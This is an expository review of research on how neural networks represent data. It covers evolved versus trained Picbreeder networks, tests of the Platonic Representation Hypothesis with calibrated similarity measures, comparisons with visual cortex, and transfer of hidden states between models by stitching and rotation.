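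The researchers tested for such differences by varying individual weights and redrawing the images. In the evolved networks, one weight controlled the height of the skull's mouth and another swung the apple's stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorted the image and broke its symmetry. The published examples are the best from each kind of network, but the researchers also released the full set. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two representations can be equivalent on all observed data and still respond differently to interventions.

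The trained network might have had an orderly representation that was hidden by a rotation. Kumar and colleagues therefore replotted its hidden states along their principal components, which made them look only slightly more organised. They also changed weights along random directions, which is equivalent to changing one weight in a randomly rotated network. The evolved network's skull image still changed in meaningful ways, and the trained network's still became distorted. Networks with only ReLU units also had disorganised patterns.

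The researchers suggested that the order of discovery explains the difference. Symmetry appeared between iterations 20 and 36 of the skull's ancestry, long before any image looked like a skull, and later networks inherited it. Gradient descent instead had the finished image as its target from the start. Brian Woolley and Stanley had earlier used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce particular Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals, so the fixed target may matter more than gradient descent.

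### How far the skull result generalises

The comparison favours the evolved networks in two ways. The target images came from those networks, so an orderly solution was certain to exist. Picbreeder's users also repeatedly chose which images would have descendants, so networks whose mutations produced appealing variations were more likely to be selected. This makes it less surprising that changing the evolved networks' weights gives recognisable images.

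The experiment also did not test whether disorder harms generalisation, because training covered every pixel of the image and left no new cases to test. Kumar and colleagues proposed, as future work, training a network to draw thousands of different skulls, which might make it more likely to represent symmetry once and reuse it. The main evidence is three images that the researchers judged by eye. They compared trained networks with evolved ones, not separate training runs with one another, so the results give little evidence about whether gradient descent produces the same disorder each time.

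The paper connects the skull to language models through examples of inconsistent behaviour. Asked to add 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, GPT-3 answered correctly in all three trials. With 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 all three times. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Such errors suggest that a model uses separate mechanisms for similar problems, but they are not direct evidence of its internal structure. Kumar and colleagues point out that the disappearance of these errors does not show that the mechanisms have merged.

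The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*. They generated data from five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three processes each produced one of three symbols and the other two each produced one of four. Each of the 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible combinations had its own token, so the tokens did not show that there were five processes.

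To predict the next token, a transformer needs to track what the earlier tokens reveal about each of the five processes. Tracking the processes separately takes two numbers each, or 10 in total, while tracking all their joint possibilities takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. In the trained transformer, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the hidden states, close to the 10 expected from separate tracking and far below the 135 expected from joint tracking. The directions for different processes were also nearly at right angles. Larger transformers, which had ample room for joint tracking, gave similar results.

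Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, so separate tracking lost useful information. The transformers still settled on about 10 dimensions early in training. With more noise, they later used more dimensions and their predictions improved. This suggests that training favours separate tracking at first, even when it is not the most accurate method.

The result shows that ordinary gradient descent can separate independent parts of a task even when the training doesn't specify them. But the transformers were small, and the researchers had built the data from separable parts. They also looked only for separate directions in the hidden space and didn't test whether a network reuses one mechanism wherever it applies. A representation could therefore pass their test for factoring and still be fractured in Kumar and colleagues' sense.

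### Changing the architecture and the training objective

Two other responses used the Picbreeder images again. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the special wiring of an evolved network, reset its other weights and retrained it by gradient descent. The retrained network had some symmetric and recognisable features, though fewer than the original.

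They also developed a pruning method that repeatedly removes one of two hidden units with similar activity and then retrains the network. In one case this reduced the number of weights from 5,477 to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric features. To measure the effect, they changed each remaining weight and asked a vision-language model whether the image still showed the same object. With the same number of weights, three standard pruning methods scored 0 on all three images, while the new method always scored above 0. The number of layers that gave the highest score differed from image to image. Which connections remain therefore seems to matter more than how many, although the measure relies on another AI model's answers.

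Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, instead added a penalty to the training objective. Stanley and Lehman, who had worked on the original paper, were among the authors. In one version, a second network compresses each hidden unit's activity across all the pixels into two numbers and then tries to reconstruct it. The main network minimises

task error + λ × reconstruction error

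where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Regular patterns are easier to reconstruct, so the penalty favours them. To avoid adapting to irregular patterns, the second network learns only from the activities it already reconstructs best.

With this penalty, gradient descent found butterfly networks with more symmetric hidden units, though not from every random start. The successful networks drew the butterfly's body slightly less accurately. The result weakens the suggestion that only an open-ended search can find orderly representations. It also supports the view that correct outputs alone are not enough to produce them, since the researchers had to add a further objective.

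They also tested whether more regular representations help with learning, using division modulo 97. Transformers on such tasks often fit the training examples long before they can solve new ones, a delay that researchers call grokking. Each transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems. The table shows the median number of steps needed to reach 99% accuracy on the other half, with the penalty applied to attention:

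| Training | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| With weight decay | 98,000 steps | 8,000 steps |
| Without weight decay | 1,255,000 steps | 11,000 steps |

Without weight decay, two of the eight runs with the penalty did not reach 99% within 4 million steps. The penalty also adds computation to each step. The speed-up is still large, and it is evidence that a pressure towards regular internal patterns can improve generalisation, at least on a task with a compact rule.

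Sheppard and colleagues describe the evidence for large language models as mixed. Researchers have found orderly curves in the hidden states for counting, colours and days of the week. But in one test, GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not affect its meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may develop unified representations for topics with plenty of training data and fractured ones elsewhere. Testing this would require measuring the internal structure for both kinds of topic in the same model, not just comparing its answers.

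## The Platonic Representation Hypothesis and its tests, 2024–2026

Most comparisons before 2024 were between networks trained on the same kind of data. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that even neural networks with different objectives, training data and modalities (kinds of data, such as images or text) "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and networks that learn from enough of them form the same picture of the world that produced them.

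The hypothesis holds that capable networks resemble one another, that the resemblance grows as networks become larger and more capable, and that what they come to share reflects the events that produced the data. Most of the later dispute is about whether the resemblance grows.

Huh and colleagues described the endpoint of convergence as a representation of the probability distribution over events in the world. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that this distribution is not itself a representation, so representations could not converge on it. Huh and colleagues did propose a specific representation, in which the similarity of two events reflects how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Their argument for it assumes that each observation identifies exactly one event, but real captions and photographs do not. They acknowledged that a picture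 can hardly convey "I believe in the freedom of speech" and that words may not capture a total solar eclipse. Models of images and text could therefore agree only as far as their inputs contain the same information.

### Mutual nearest neighbours

Huh and colleagues measured agreement between two networks with mutual nearest neighbours. For each item, they listed the k items with the closest hidden states in one network, and did the same for the other. The score is the share of these neighbours that appear on both lists, averaged over all items. To compare an image model with a language model, they gave the image model a picture and the language model its caption.

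In the example below, each model places five items on a line, and k is 2.

| Item | Position in image model | Position in language model | Neighbours in image model | Neighbours in language model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | Dog, fox | Dog, car | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 1 | Cat, fox | Cat, car | 1 |
| Fox | 3 | 8 | Dog, cat | Bus, car | 0 |
| Car | 10 | 3 | Bus, fox | Bus, dog | 1 |
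| Bus | 12 | 4 | Car, fox | Car, dog | 1 |

The models share four of ten neighbours, so the score is 0.4. Distances affect the score only by determining which points count as neighbours.

A score of 0.4 here is no evidence that the models agree. If each model chose two neighbours at random from the other four items, the two lists would share one item on average, for a score of 0.5.

### Pictures and captions

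Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with k set to 10. Models that did well on more of 19 other image tasks also agreed more with one another. However, 56 of the 78 had trained on special collections of realistic or synthetic images, so the strong models may agree partly because they learned from similar photographs.

The main experiment used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions, again with k set to 10. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. The vision models included some trained to classify images, some trained on images without labels, and CLIP models, which were trained to match images with text. For each pair of models, the researchers compared the layers of one with those of the other and kept the highest score.

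Language models that predicted text better also had representations more similar to those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Among the vision models, the CLIP models' representations were the most similar to those of the language models, as one would expect because CLIP is trained to match images with text. The similarity fell after the CLIP models were trained further to classify images.

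The scores reached only about 0.16, which means that the models shared an average of 1.6 of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Two unrelated layers would share about 0.1, so the agreement is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences. Short captions may explain part of it, because more detailed captions raised the scores in another experiment.

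The result also depended on how they measured similarity. At first, CKA showed only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They argued that CKA was too strict because it counts the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. When they restricted CKA to near neighbours, the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the link between performance and similarity as limited to neighbour overlap. The evidence therefore concerns only which items lie closest together, not the whole shared model of reality that the hypothesis proposes.

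### Why unrelated networks score above zero

Gröger and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same pictures and captions on 204 pairs of vision and language models. They argued that larger models can get higher similarity scores without being more alike.

One is width, the number of units in a layer. CKA adds up a squared total for every pair of units across the two layers. With a limited number of inputs, even unrelated units rarely give a total of exactly zero, and squaring makes every chance deviation positive. Wider layers have more pairs, so they add up more of these deviations.

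Suppose that each layer has d unrelated units with an average activity of 0 and a variance of 1, and that there are n inputs. The chance covariance between two units has an average square of about 1/n, so the d² pairs across the layers contribute about d²/n. Within a layer, the units' covariances with themselves contribute about d, and chance covariances between different units contribute about d²/n more. CKA divides the first quantity by the total within a layer:

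CKA ≈ (d²/n) / (d + d²/n) = d / (n + d)

When d is much smaller than n, this is roughly d/n, the order of magnitude that Gröger and colleagues derived. With 1,024 inputs, unrelated layers would score about 0.11 with 128 units each, 0.5 with 1,024, and 0.89 with 8,192. Units in real layers are correlated, which lowers this baseline but does not remove it.

Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. If each network's k neighbours are drawn at random from the other n − 1 items, a neighbour on one list has a k/(n − 1) chance of being on the other, so the expected score is also k/(n − 1), whatever the networks' width. In Huh and colleagues' experiment, this is 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

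The other problem comes from keeping only the best score from many pairs of layers. Suppose unrelated layers score 0.10 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, the best of 100 would average about 0.125 and the best of 1,000 about 0.132. Real layers are not independent, so the effect is usually smaller, but deeper models still give more chances for a high score. Larger models tend to be both wider and deeper.

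### Correcting the scores by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures. This breaks any real correspondence between the models but leaves each layer's width and activity unchanged. They compared all the layers again, using the same shuffle throughout, and kept the highest score. Repeating this hundreds of times showed how high the best score tends to be by chance. If c is a threshold that only about 5% of these chance scores exceed, the calibrated score is

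(observed score − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if the observed score is below c. For example, an observed score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. A perfect score remains 1.

They then calculated how closely each measure tracked the capability of the language models, before and after calibration:

| Measure | Correlation with capability before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
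| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Unbiased CKA corrects for the limited number of inputs. Procrustes distance, which the researchers calculated on a smaller set of models, measures how closely two sets of hidden states match after the best rotation. These measures, which compare the whole arrangement of points, lost most or all of their trend, but agreement about neighbours kept its trend.

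After calibration, all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure, which suggests that the global geometries of vision and language models are related. But calibration weakened the evidence that these geometries become more alike as models improve.

Gröger and colleagues proposed a narrower claim in place of the Platonic hypothesis. Their Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis is that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships. The team found a similar pattern when they compared language models with video models, although neighbour agreement rose only for the larger video models.

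They also tested whether the models agreed on the exact distances between neighbours, using a version of CKA that counts only very close items as similar. After calibration, hardly any agreement remained. But this may be a weak test, because at such a narrow setting almost every pair of items counts as dissimilar in both models. Raw scores are therefore close to 1, which leaves little room for real agreement to show.

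### Can calibration remove a real trend?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argued that the correction itself could have removed the trend in CKA. Their argument starts from the fact that the chance level of CKA differs from layer to layer. It depends on the layer's effective dimension, r, which is large when activity varies about equally in many directions and small when a few directions dominate:

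r = (sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

A layer's effective dimension, r, is 4 if its variance is spread equally over four directions, but only 100/82, or about 1.2, if it has two directions with variances of 9 and 1. The average CKA after shuffling is √(r₁r₂)/(n − 1), where r₁ and r₂ are the effective dimensions of the two layers and n is the number of inputs.

When researchers keep only the best score from each shuffle, the threshold tends to follow the pair of layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the best real score. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.40 and its threshold is 0.10, so its calibrated score is 0.33. A larger model has a best score of 0.50, but another of its layers raises the threshold to 0.35. Its calibrated score is therefore 0.23, and it appears less similar than the small model. If the chance level at the larger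 model's best layer is 0.10, a threshold near that level would give a calibrated score of about 0.44, and the larger model would appear more similar.

Shi and colleagues tested this explanation on four families of language models. The table shows the correlation between model size and the best CKA score, averaged over vision models:

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
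| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia it grew more slowly, and the trend remained. The researchers could also predict the thresholds from each model's hidden states alone, which is good evidence that they had identified what determines them. When they chose the layers in advance, either halfway through each model or at its end, calibration did not reverse the trend in any family. They concluded that global convergence remains an open question.

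Their explanation is incomplete. Shi and colleagues had predicted that calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the best would preserve the direction of the LLaMA-1 trend, but the correlation fell to −0.88. That family also had only three sizes, too few for a reliable trend.

The two groups also got different results for unbiased CKA, whose chance level is already about zero. Calibration removed the trend in unbiased CKA in Gröger and colleagues' analysis, but changed that trend by at most 0.06 in any of Shi and colleagues' four model families. This may be because Gröger and colleagues ranked all the language models together by capability, while Shi and colleagues compared models by size within each family.

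Even neighbour agreement can depend on how researchers prepare the hidden states. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme activity values and then scaled each hidden state to the same length. When Shi and colleagues did the same for the middle layers of BLOOMZ, model size had a correlation of 0.70 with CKA and 0.84 with neighbour overlap. When they only scaled the hidden states, the correlations were −1.00 and −0.92. Calibration does not correct for this, because it starts from hidden states that have already been prepared.

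Shi and colleagues placed the competing claims in a "lattice" that orders tests of agreement by strictness. The Platonic hypothesis concerns the strictest test, agreement on every distance, but its evidence comes from one of the weakest, agreement on nearest neighbours. For models that have already finished training, the lattice organises results more than it predicts which tests the models will pass.

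### Global structure without distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues changed two things at once when they compared neighbour overlap with CKA. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The difference between the two measures' trends could therefore come from either the scale they compare or their use of exact distances.

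To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global measure that ignores exact distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, which is built by repeatedly adding the shortest link that joins two unconnected groups. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these links that appear in both models' trees.

This score also rose with model capability after calibration. Across the 204 pairs of models, its rank correlation with neighbour overlap was 0.968. You et al. concluded that models converge on global structure as well as local neighbourhoods, if the comparison ignores exact distances.

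They then made both scores depend on distance. After scaling each model's distances to a common range, they gave each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log(distance in one model / distance in the other)| / τ)

where a smaller τ makes the test stricter. If the distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 for τ = 1, 0.39 for τ = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 for τ = 0.01. The average calibrated scores fell in a similar way at both scales:

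| τ | Share of neighbour score that remained | Share of tree score that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

As You and colleagues acknowledged, a stricter test must lower the scores. But the scores also rose less steeply with model capability, which is more informative. Larger models agreed more on which items belong together, but their agreement on how far apart the items are improved much less.

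Shi and colleagues disputed that the trees are separate evidence of global structure. Every spanning tree links each item to its nearest neighbour, because that is the shortest way to connect the item to the rest. These links made up about 88% of the links that models shared. The other links in the trees, which connect larger groups, matched more often than chance in nearly all pairs of models, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grew with model size. The trees therefore add little evidence that models increasingly agree on structure beyond nearest neighbours.

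Vision and language models might also disagree because they stretch distances differently, even though they rank them in the same order. If so, a rising curve should convert one model's distances into the other's. Shi and colleagues found that allowing any such curve, instead of a straight line, typically explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch.

### Larger sets of pictures

Neighbour scores also fall when researchers compare more items without changing k. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of pictures from 256 to 16,384, the typical score for vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. Some researchers took such drops as a sign that vision and language models share only coarse structure.

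The chance level fell even faster, from 0.039 to 0.0006, so the models went from about 2 to about 14 times chance. In a larger collection, a picture's ten nearest neighbours lie closer to it, so the models must make finer distinctions to agree on them. When the researchers increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of pictures, the scores stayed fairly stable. A score such as 0.16 therefore means little unless the numbers of items and neighbours are also reported.

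The same experiment included copies of one language model, Pythia-410M, trained from different random starts. The copies' agreement on neighbours hardly changed as the collection grew, so they still agreed on fine distinctions, while models of different modalities agreed less and less.

### Untrained models that agree more than trained ones

To show that training produces convergence, researchers also need to know how similar models are before training. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 14 language models on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.612 between trained models and 0.864 between versions with random weights. Usama and Chang concluded that models start out similar because of their shared architecture and that training makes them less similar.

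The known biases of CKA could explain part of this result. Language models often have thousands of units per layer, so comparing them on only 800 problems gives CKA a high chance level. The trained and untrained versions have the same widths, but their effective dimensions may differ. If random weights spread activity over more directions, the untrained models would have the higher chance level.

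Bias in CKA cannot be the whole explanation, because untrained models were also more alike than trained ones in neighbour overlap, which measures how far models place the same problems close together. The overlap was 0.592 for untrained models and 0.435 for trained ones, with a chance level of about 0.01.

This agreement probably came from the problems themselves. A transformer with random weights still combines information from the words in its input, so problems with similar wording or layout can produce similar hidden states. Different untrained models would then show the same similarities. Shuffling would not remove this agreement from the calibrated score, because it tests for any relationship between two models, learned or not. Comparing similarities in the hidden states with similarities in wording would test this explanation more directly.

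The average for trained models also seems to combine very different values from different layers. In the layers before a probe could predict whether the model would answer correctly, CKA between trained models was 0.875, about the same as between untrained ones. In later layers it was 0.274. The trained models may therefore diverge mainly while computing their answers. Kornblith and colleagues had found that trained image networks were much more similar to each other than to untrained ones, but that comparison does not show how similar untrained networks are to each other.

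Usama and Chang also found that models agreed more on problems that most of them failed (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most of them solved (0.830). They considered this the opposite of what the Platonic hypothesis predicts, which is that models should agree most where they represent the world correctly. In mathematics the pattern reversed, with scores of 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. They suggested that mathematical problems allow fewer correct methods, so successful models have to work more alike.

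### What 162 vision models share

A single similarity score does not show which features two models share. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) examined 162 vision models using 12 photographs of each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each model, they used the hidden states from the layer just before the output to calculate the similarity of every pair of photographs.

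They then described each photograph by 50 non-negative numbers, or dimensions, chosen so that multiplying two photographs' corresponding numbers and adding the products gives approximately their similarity. Suppose one dimension is high for animals and another is high for food. Counting only these two, a dog with values of 0.9 and 0 and a cat with 0.8 and 0 would have a similarity of 0.72, while the dog and an apple with 0 and 0.9 would have a similarity of 0.

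Mahner and colleagues matched the dimensions of each model one to one with those of every other model. A dimension's universality score is its average agreement with its matches, corrected for chance. The 8,100 scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Separate analyses of the same model typically agreed at about 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions scored well below what the method could reach.

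For each of 1,059 dimensions, people then looked at the photographs with the highest values and judged what those photographs had in common. They could not interpret any pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. About 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped photographs by meaning, or by both meaning and appearance, for example as animals, food or household objects. Dimensions based only on appearance, such as colour or texture, were about equally common at every level of universality.

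Dimensions from untrained networks scored close to zero. Usama and Chang got a different result for language models, but they measured overall agreement among untrained models, whereas Mahner and colleagues looked for particular dimensions that recur across trained vision models. Untrained networks could agree with one another without having any of the dimensions that training produces.

Differences in architecture, training objective, training data, model size and performance did not explain why some models had more universal dimensions than others. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that scale and competence drive convergence, at least among vision models. But these factors could still matter if nearly all the models share them, because a shared factor cannot explain differences between models. For example, most of the models learned from photographs that people took of things that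 interested them.

Dimensions specific to one model contributed about as much to its table of similarities as the shared dimensions did. The models therefore share a set of recognisable object categories, but each also has much structure of its own that people usually cannot interpret.

### Comparisons with visual cortex

The shared dimensions appear to matter for biological vision too. Mahner and colleagues found that models with more universal dimensions better predicted human similarity judgements and the activity of neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex. Brains and networks learn in different ways, so if they have some of the same dimensions, the likely causes include the structure of natural images and the demands of recognising objects.

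In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) trained vision models that differed systematically in design, amount of training and data. The models first came to resemble early sensory areas of the human brain. They needed much more training data to resemble later areas, including the prefrontal cortex.

Brain scans of people looking at scenes give less support to the idea that modality doesn't matter. *Convergent transformations of visual representation in brains and models* (2025) describes two pathways that recur across people, one for the structure of a scene and one for social and biological content. The successive layers of vision networks matched this organisation, but those of language models did not. Language models and vision models may represent the same pictures as similar, even if language models don't process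 information in the same order as the visual brain.

A network can also predict neural activity without recognising objects the way the brain does. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) attributes the match between networks and human visual processing to texture-like features, and notes that networks that recognise objects better do not reliably predict neural responses better. When texture and shape vary together in the pictures, the mimic effect that Dujmović and colleagues described makes this difference easy to miss.

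## Transferring hidden states from one network to another, 2014–2026

A similarity score can show that two networks arrange the same inputs in similar ways, but not that either network could use the other's hidden states. To test this, researchers insert a hidden state from one network into another and check whether the second network's later layers produce the right output.

Zhang and Xin (2026) trained a linear map from the hidden states of Pythia-160M to those of the larger Pythia-410M, using questions that take several steps of reasoning. The translated states had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with Pythia-410M's own, but inserting them did not improve its answers. A small difference between hidden states can matter if the output depends on it. For example, the hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they have opposite effects if the next layer uses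 only the second unit.

### Stitching two networks together

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, connected the early layers of one trained image network to the later layers of another through a new "stitching" layer, and trained only that layer. They called the combined networks "Franken-CNNs" and counted the two representations as equivalent if the combined network performed as well as the original.

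In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak measured how much a network's error rises when another network's early layers replace its own. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starts, the rise was at most 3 percentage points. Between ImageNet networks trained with labels and ones trained by self-supervision, it was at most 5 points, although the similarity of such pairs under CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9. The two measures can disagree because CKA compares all the activity in a layer. Adding 1,000 units that carry only random noise to a layer lowers its CKA with other layers, but the stitching layer that connects the two networks can filter them out.

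The main worry is that the stitching layer, which is trained on the task, may build useful features itself. Bansal and colleagues therefore kept that layer simple and also stitched in the early layers of an untrained network. The error rose sharply, especially when they replaced more layers, so the stitching layer could not build good features from random ones.

Even with this control, if the donor has already separated the categories, the stitching layer can convert each one into whatever activity makes the recipient give the right answer, including activity the recipient would never produce itself. *Model Stitching* (2023) reports that, when measured by stitching, a donor's layer appears similar to all the earlier layers of the recipient. This supports the concern, because layers at such different stages should not be interchangeable.

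*Swarm Telepathy* (Gutfreund, 2026) describes a trained translator that passes one language model's key-value cache, the record a transformer keeps of text it has already processed, to another model. In tests on 12 models from six families, agents that communicated this way were on average 40% more accurate than agents that exchanged text. The translator needed up to 50 million tokens of training, so its success is weaker evidence that the models already represented the text alike than success without training would be.

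### Reordering the units

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) tested for agreement between two networks by reordering the hidden units of one to match those of the other, then averaging their weights. They did this without adding a trained layer.

Averaging the weights of two networks can fail when their units are in different orders. For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute the absolute value of x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with incoming weights of 1 and −1. A second network might have the same units in the opposite order, with weights of −1 and 1. Averaging the two gives incoming weights of 0 and 0, so the averaged network always outputs 0. If the second network's units are swapped first, the averaged network still computes the absolute value.

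The researchers measured the loss barrier, which is the highest error on the straight line between the two sets of weights minus the average error at its ends. After reordering, the barrier disappeared for networks trained on handwritten digits and for wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, and it fell by 67% for networks trained on ImageNet. Reordering did not remove the barrier between narrow networks or between networks early in training.

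Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect in this way. The agreement they found therefore depends on which solutions training tends to reach, not just on the architecture. Where the search failed, it may have missed a good ordering, because a three-layer network with 512 units per layer has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ of them. The researchers suspected that linear relationships other than reordering also connect the hidden layers of separately trained networks.

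### Translation without paired examples

Stitching requires the task's correct answers. If two networks' geometries are similar enough, researchers should be able to match them without knowing in advance which hidden states correspond.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, used a method called vec2vec to translate one model's text embeddings into another's. Text embeddings are lists of numbers that encoder networks produce to summarise whole texts. The training data were a million texts embedded by one model and a million different texts embedded by the other. A second network was trained to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator was trained to make the two indistinguishable. The training objective also required the translator to preserve similarities between embeddings and to recover the original when an embedding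 was translated there and back.

To test the translator, the researchers checked how often a translated embedding was closer to the target model's embedding of the same text than to any other candidate. Most tests used 8,192 candidates, so guessing would succeed about 0.01% of the time. The first three rows of the table cover models built on different underlying networks. When two models were built on the same network, their embeddings often matched without translation.

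| Test | Correct matches across model pairs |
|---|---|
| Text like the training text | 82–100% |
| Tweets (800 candidates) | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| Translation to or from CLIP | 0–72% |

The method worked very well on text similar to its training data, but much less well on medical records. Training was also unreliable. For one pair of unrelated models, only three of 15 random starts reached 80% accuracy within the allotted time. The published scores come from the best of several runs. Jha and colleagues proposed a "strong" version of the Platonic hypothesis, in which such translations can always be learned between models with the same objective and modality. Their successes support this for some text encoders, all of which were trained to place similar texts close together.

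Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, matched images to words. They averaged a vision model's embeddings for each of ten categories, did the same for a language model, and searched for the pairing that made the distances between categories most alike in the two models. Guessing would get 10% of the categories right. The best vision model, DINOv2, got 80% right on CIFAR-10 with one language model and 100% on CINIC-10, a similar image collection, with another.

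Accuracy fell as the number of categories grew. For these larger tests, Schnaus and colleagues had used the true pairing to select categories on which the models agreed, so the results show only that some large sets can be matched. When they let an algorithm group the CIFAR-10 images without labels and then matched the groups to words, at most 51.1% of the images got the right label. Distances can also be ambiguous. For example, if cats and dogs were equally far from every other category, swapping them would leave all the distances unchanged. They concluded that existing models do not allow arbitrary embeddings to be matched.

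### Moving a fact between language models

In *Plato's Key* (November 2026), Cheng, Liu and colleagues at Stanford tested whether one language model could use another's hidden states after only rotating and rescaling them. They built on the idea that a model recalls a fact much like looking up an entry in a table. Its early and middle layers turn the subject, such as "France", into a key, and its later layers use the key to retrieve the answer.

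The experiment replaces one key. Given "The capital of Germany is", the recipient would normally answer "Berlin". The researchers take the donor's hidden state at "France", rotate and scale it, and put it in place of the recipient's hidden state at "Germany". If the recipient now answers "Paris", the transfer has succeeded. The formula is

ẑ_B = μ_B + sR(z_A − μ_A)

Here z_A is the donor's hidden state, μ_A and μ_B are the average keys in the donor and the recipient, R is the rotation, s is the scale and ẑ_B is the state to insert. If the donor's average is (1, 1) and its state for France is (3, 1), subtracting the average gives (2, 0). Rotating this a quarter turn anticlockwise gives (0, 2), and scaling it by s = 1.5 gives (0, 3). If the recipient's average is (5, 2), adding it gives an inserted state of (5, 5).

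The researchers calculated R directly from fewer than 5,000 facts that both models recall. They subtracted each model's average key from its keys and put the results in two matrices, Z_A for the donor and Z_B for the recipient, with one column per fact. The singular value decomposition of Z_B Z_Aᵀ is UΣVᵀ, where U and V act as rotations and Σ as a stretch. Dropping the stretch leaves R = UVᵀ, the rotation that brings the two sets of keys closest together. R may include a reflection, and between models of different widths it keeps only as many directions as the narrower model has. The scale s is the overall size of Z_B divided by that of Z_A, which makes the donor's keys about as spread out as the recipient's.

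Cheng and colleagues used 12 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 27 billion parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers). They tested 20 pairs of models on facts from a set of 8,800 about capitals, authors and 14 other relations. For comparison, they also replaced the recipient's hidden state for its original subject, such as "Germany", with its own hidden state for the donor's subject, such as "France".

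| Donor and recipient | Donor's state after rotation | Recipient's own state |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B to Llama 3.2 3B | 43% | 46% |
| GLM-4 9B to Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 57% |
| Gemma 2 9B to Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 27B to Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B to Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 14B to Qwen2.5 7B | 37% | 56% |
| Median of all 20 pairs | 41% | 55% |

Controls such as random rotations and rotations fitted after shuffling the facts succeeded at most 2.2% of the time, so the median of 41% is strong evidence that the recipients could use the rotated states. The failures are best judged against the 55% figure, because replacing a single hidden state often fails even when the new state comes from the same model.

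More flexible maps rarely did better. Ridge regression, which can also stretch some directions more than others, beat the rotation in one pair and did worse in 11. With its scale corrected, it did better in four pairs and worse in three, with no significant difference in the other 13. Most of its disadvantage seems to have come from the size of its outputs. A rotation is enough to transfer many facts, but the comparison does not establish that the models' hidden spaces differ only by a rotation.

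Rotating the donor's states and scaling them all by the same factor preserves the relative distances between them. Matching these distances across networks is a stricter form of agreement than sharing neighbours, which Gröger and colleagues found between vision and language models. However, a transfer can work without an exact match, because an inserted state only has to be close enough to produce the right answer.

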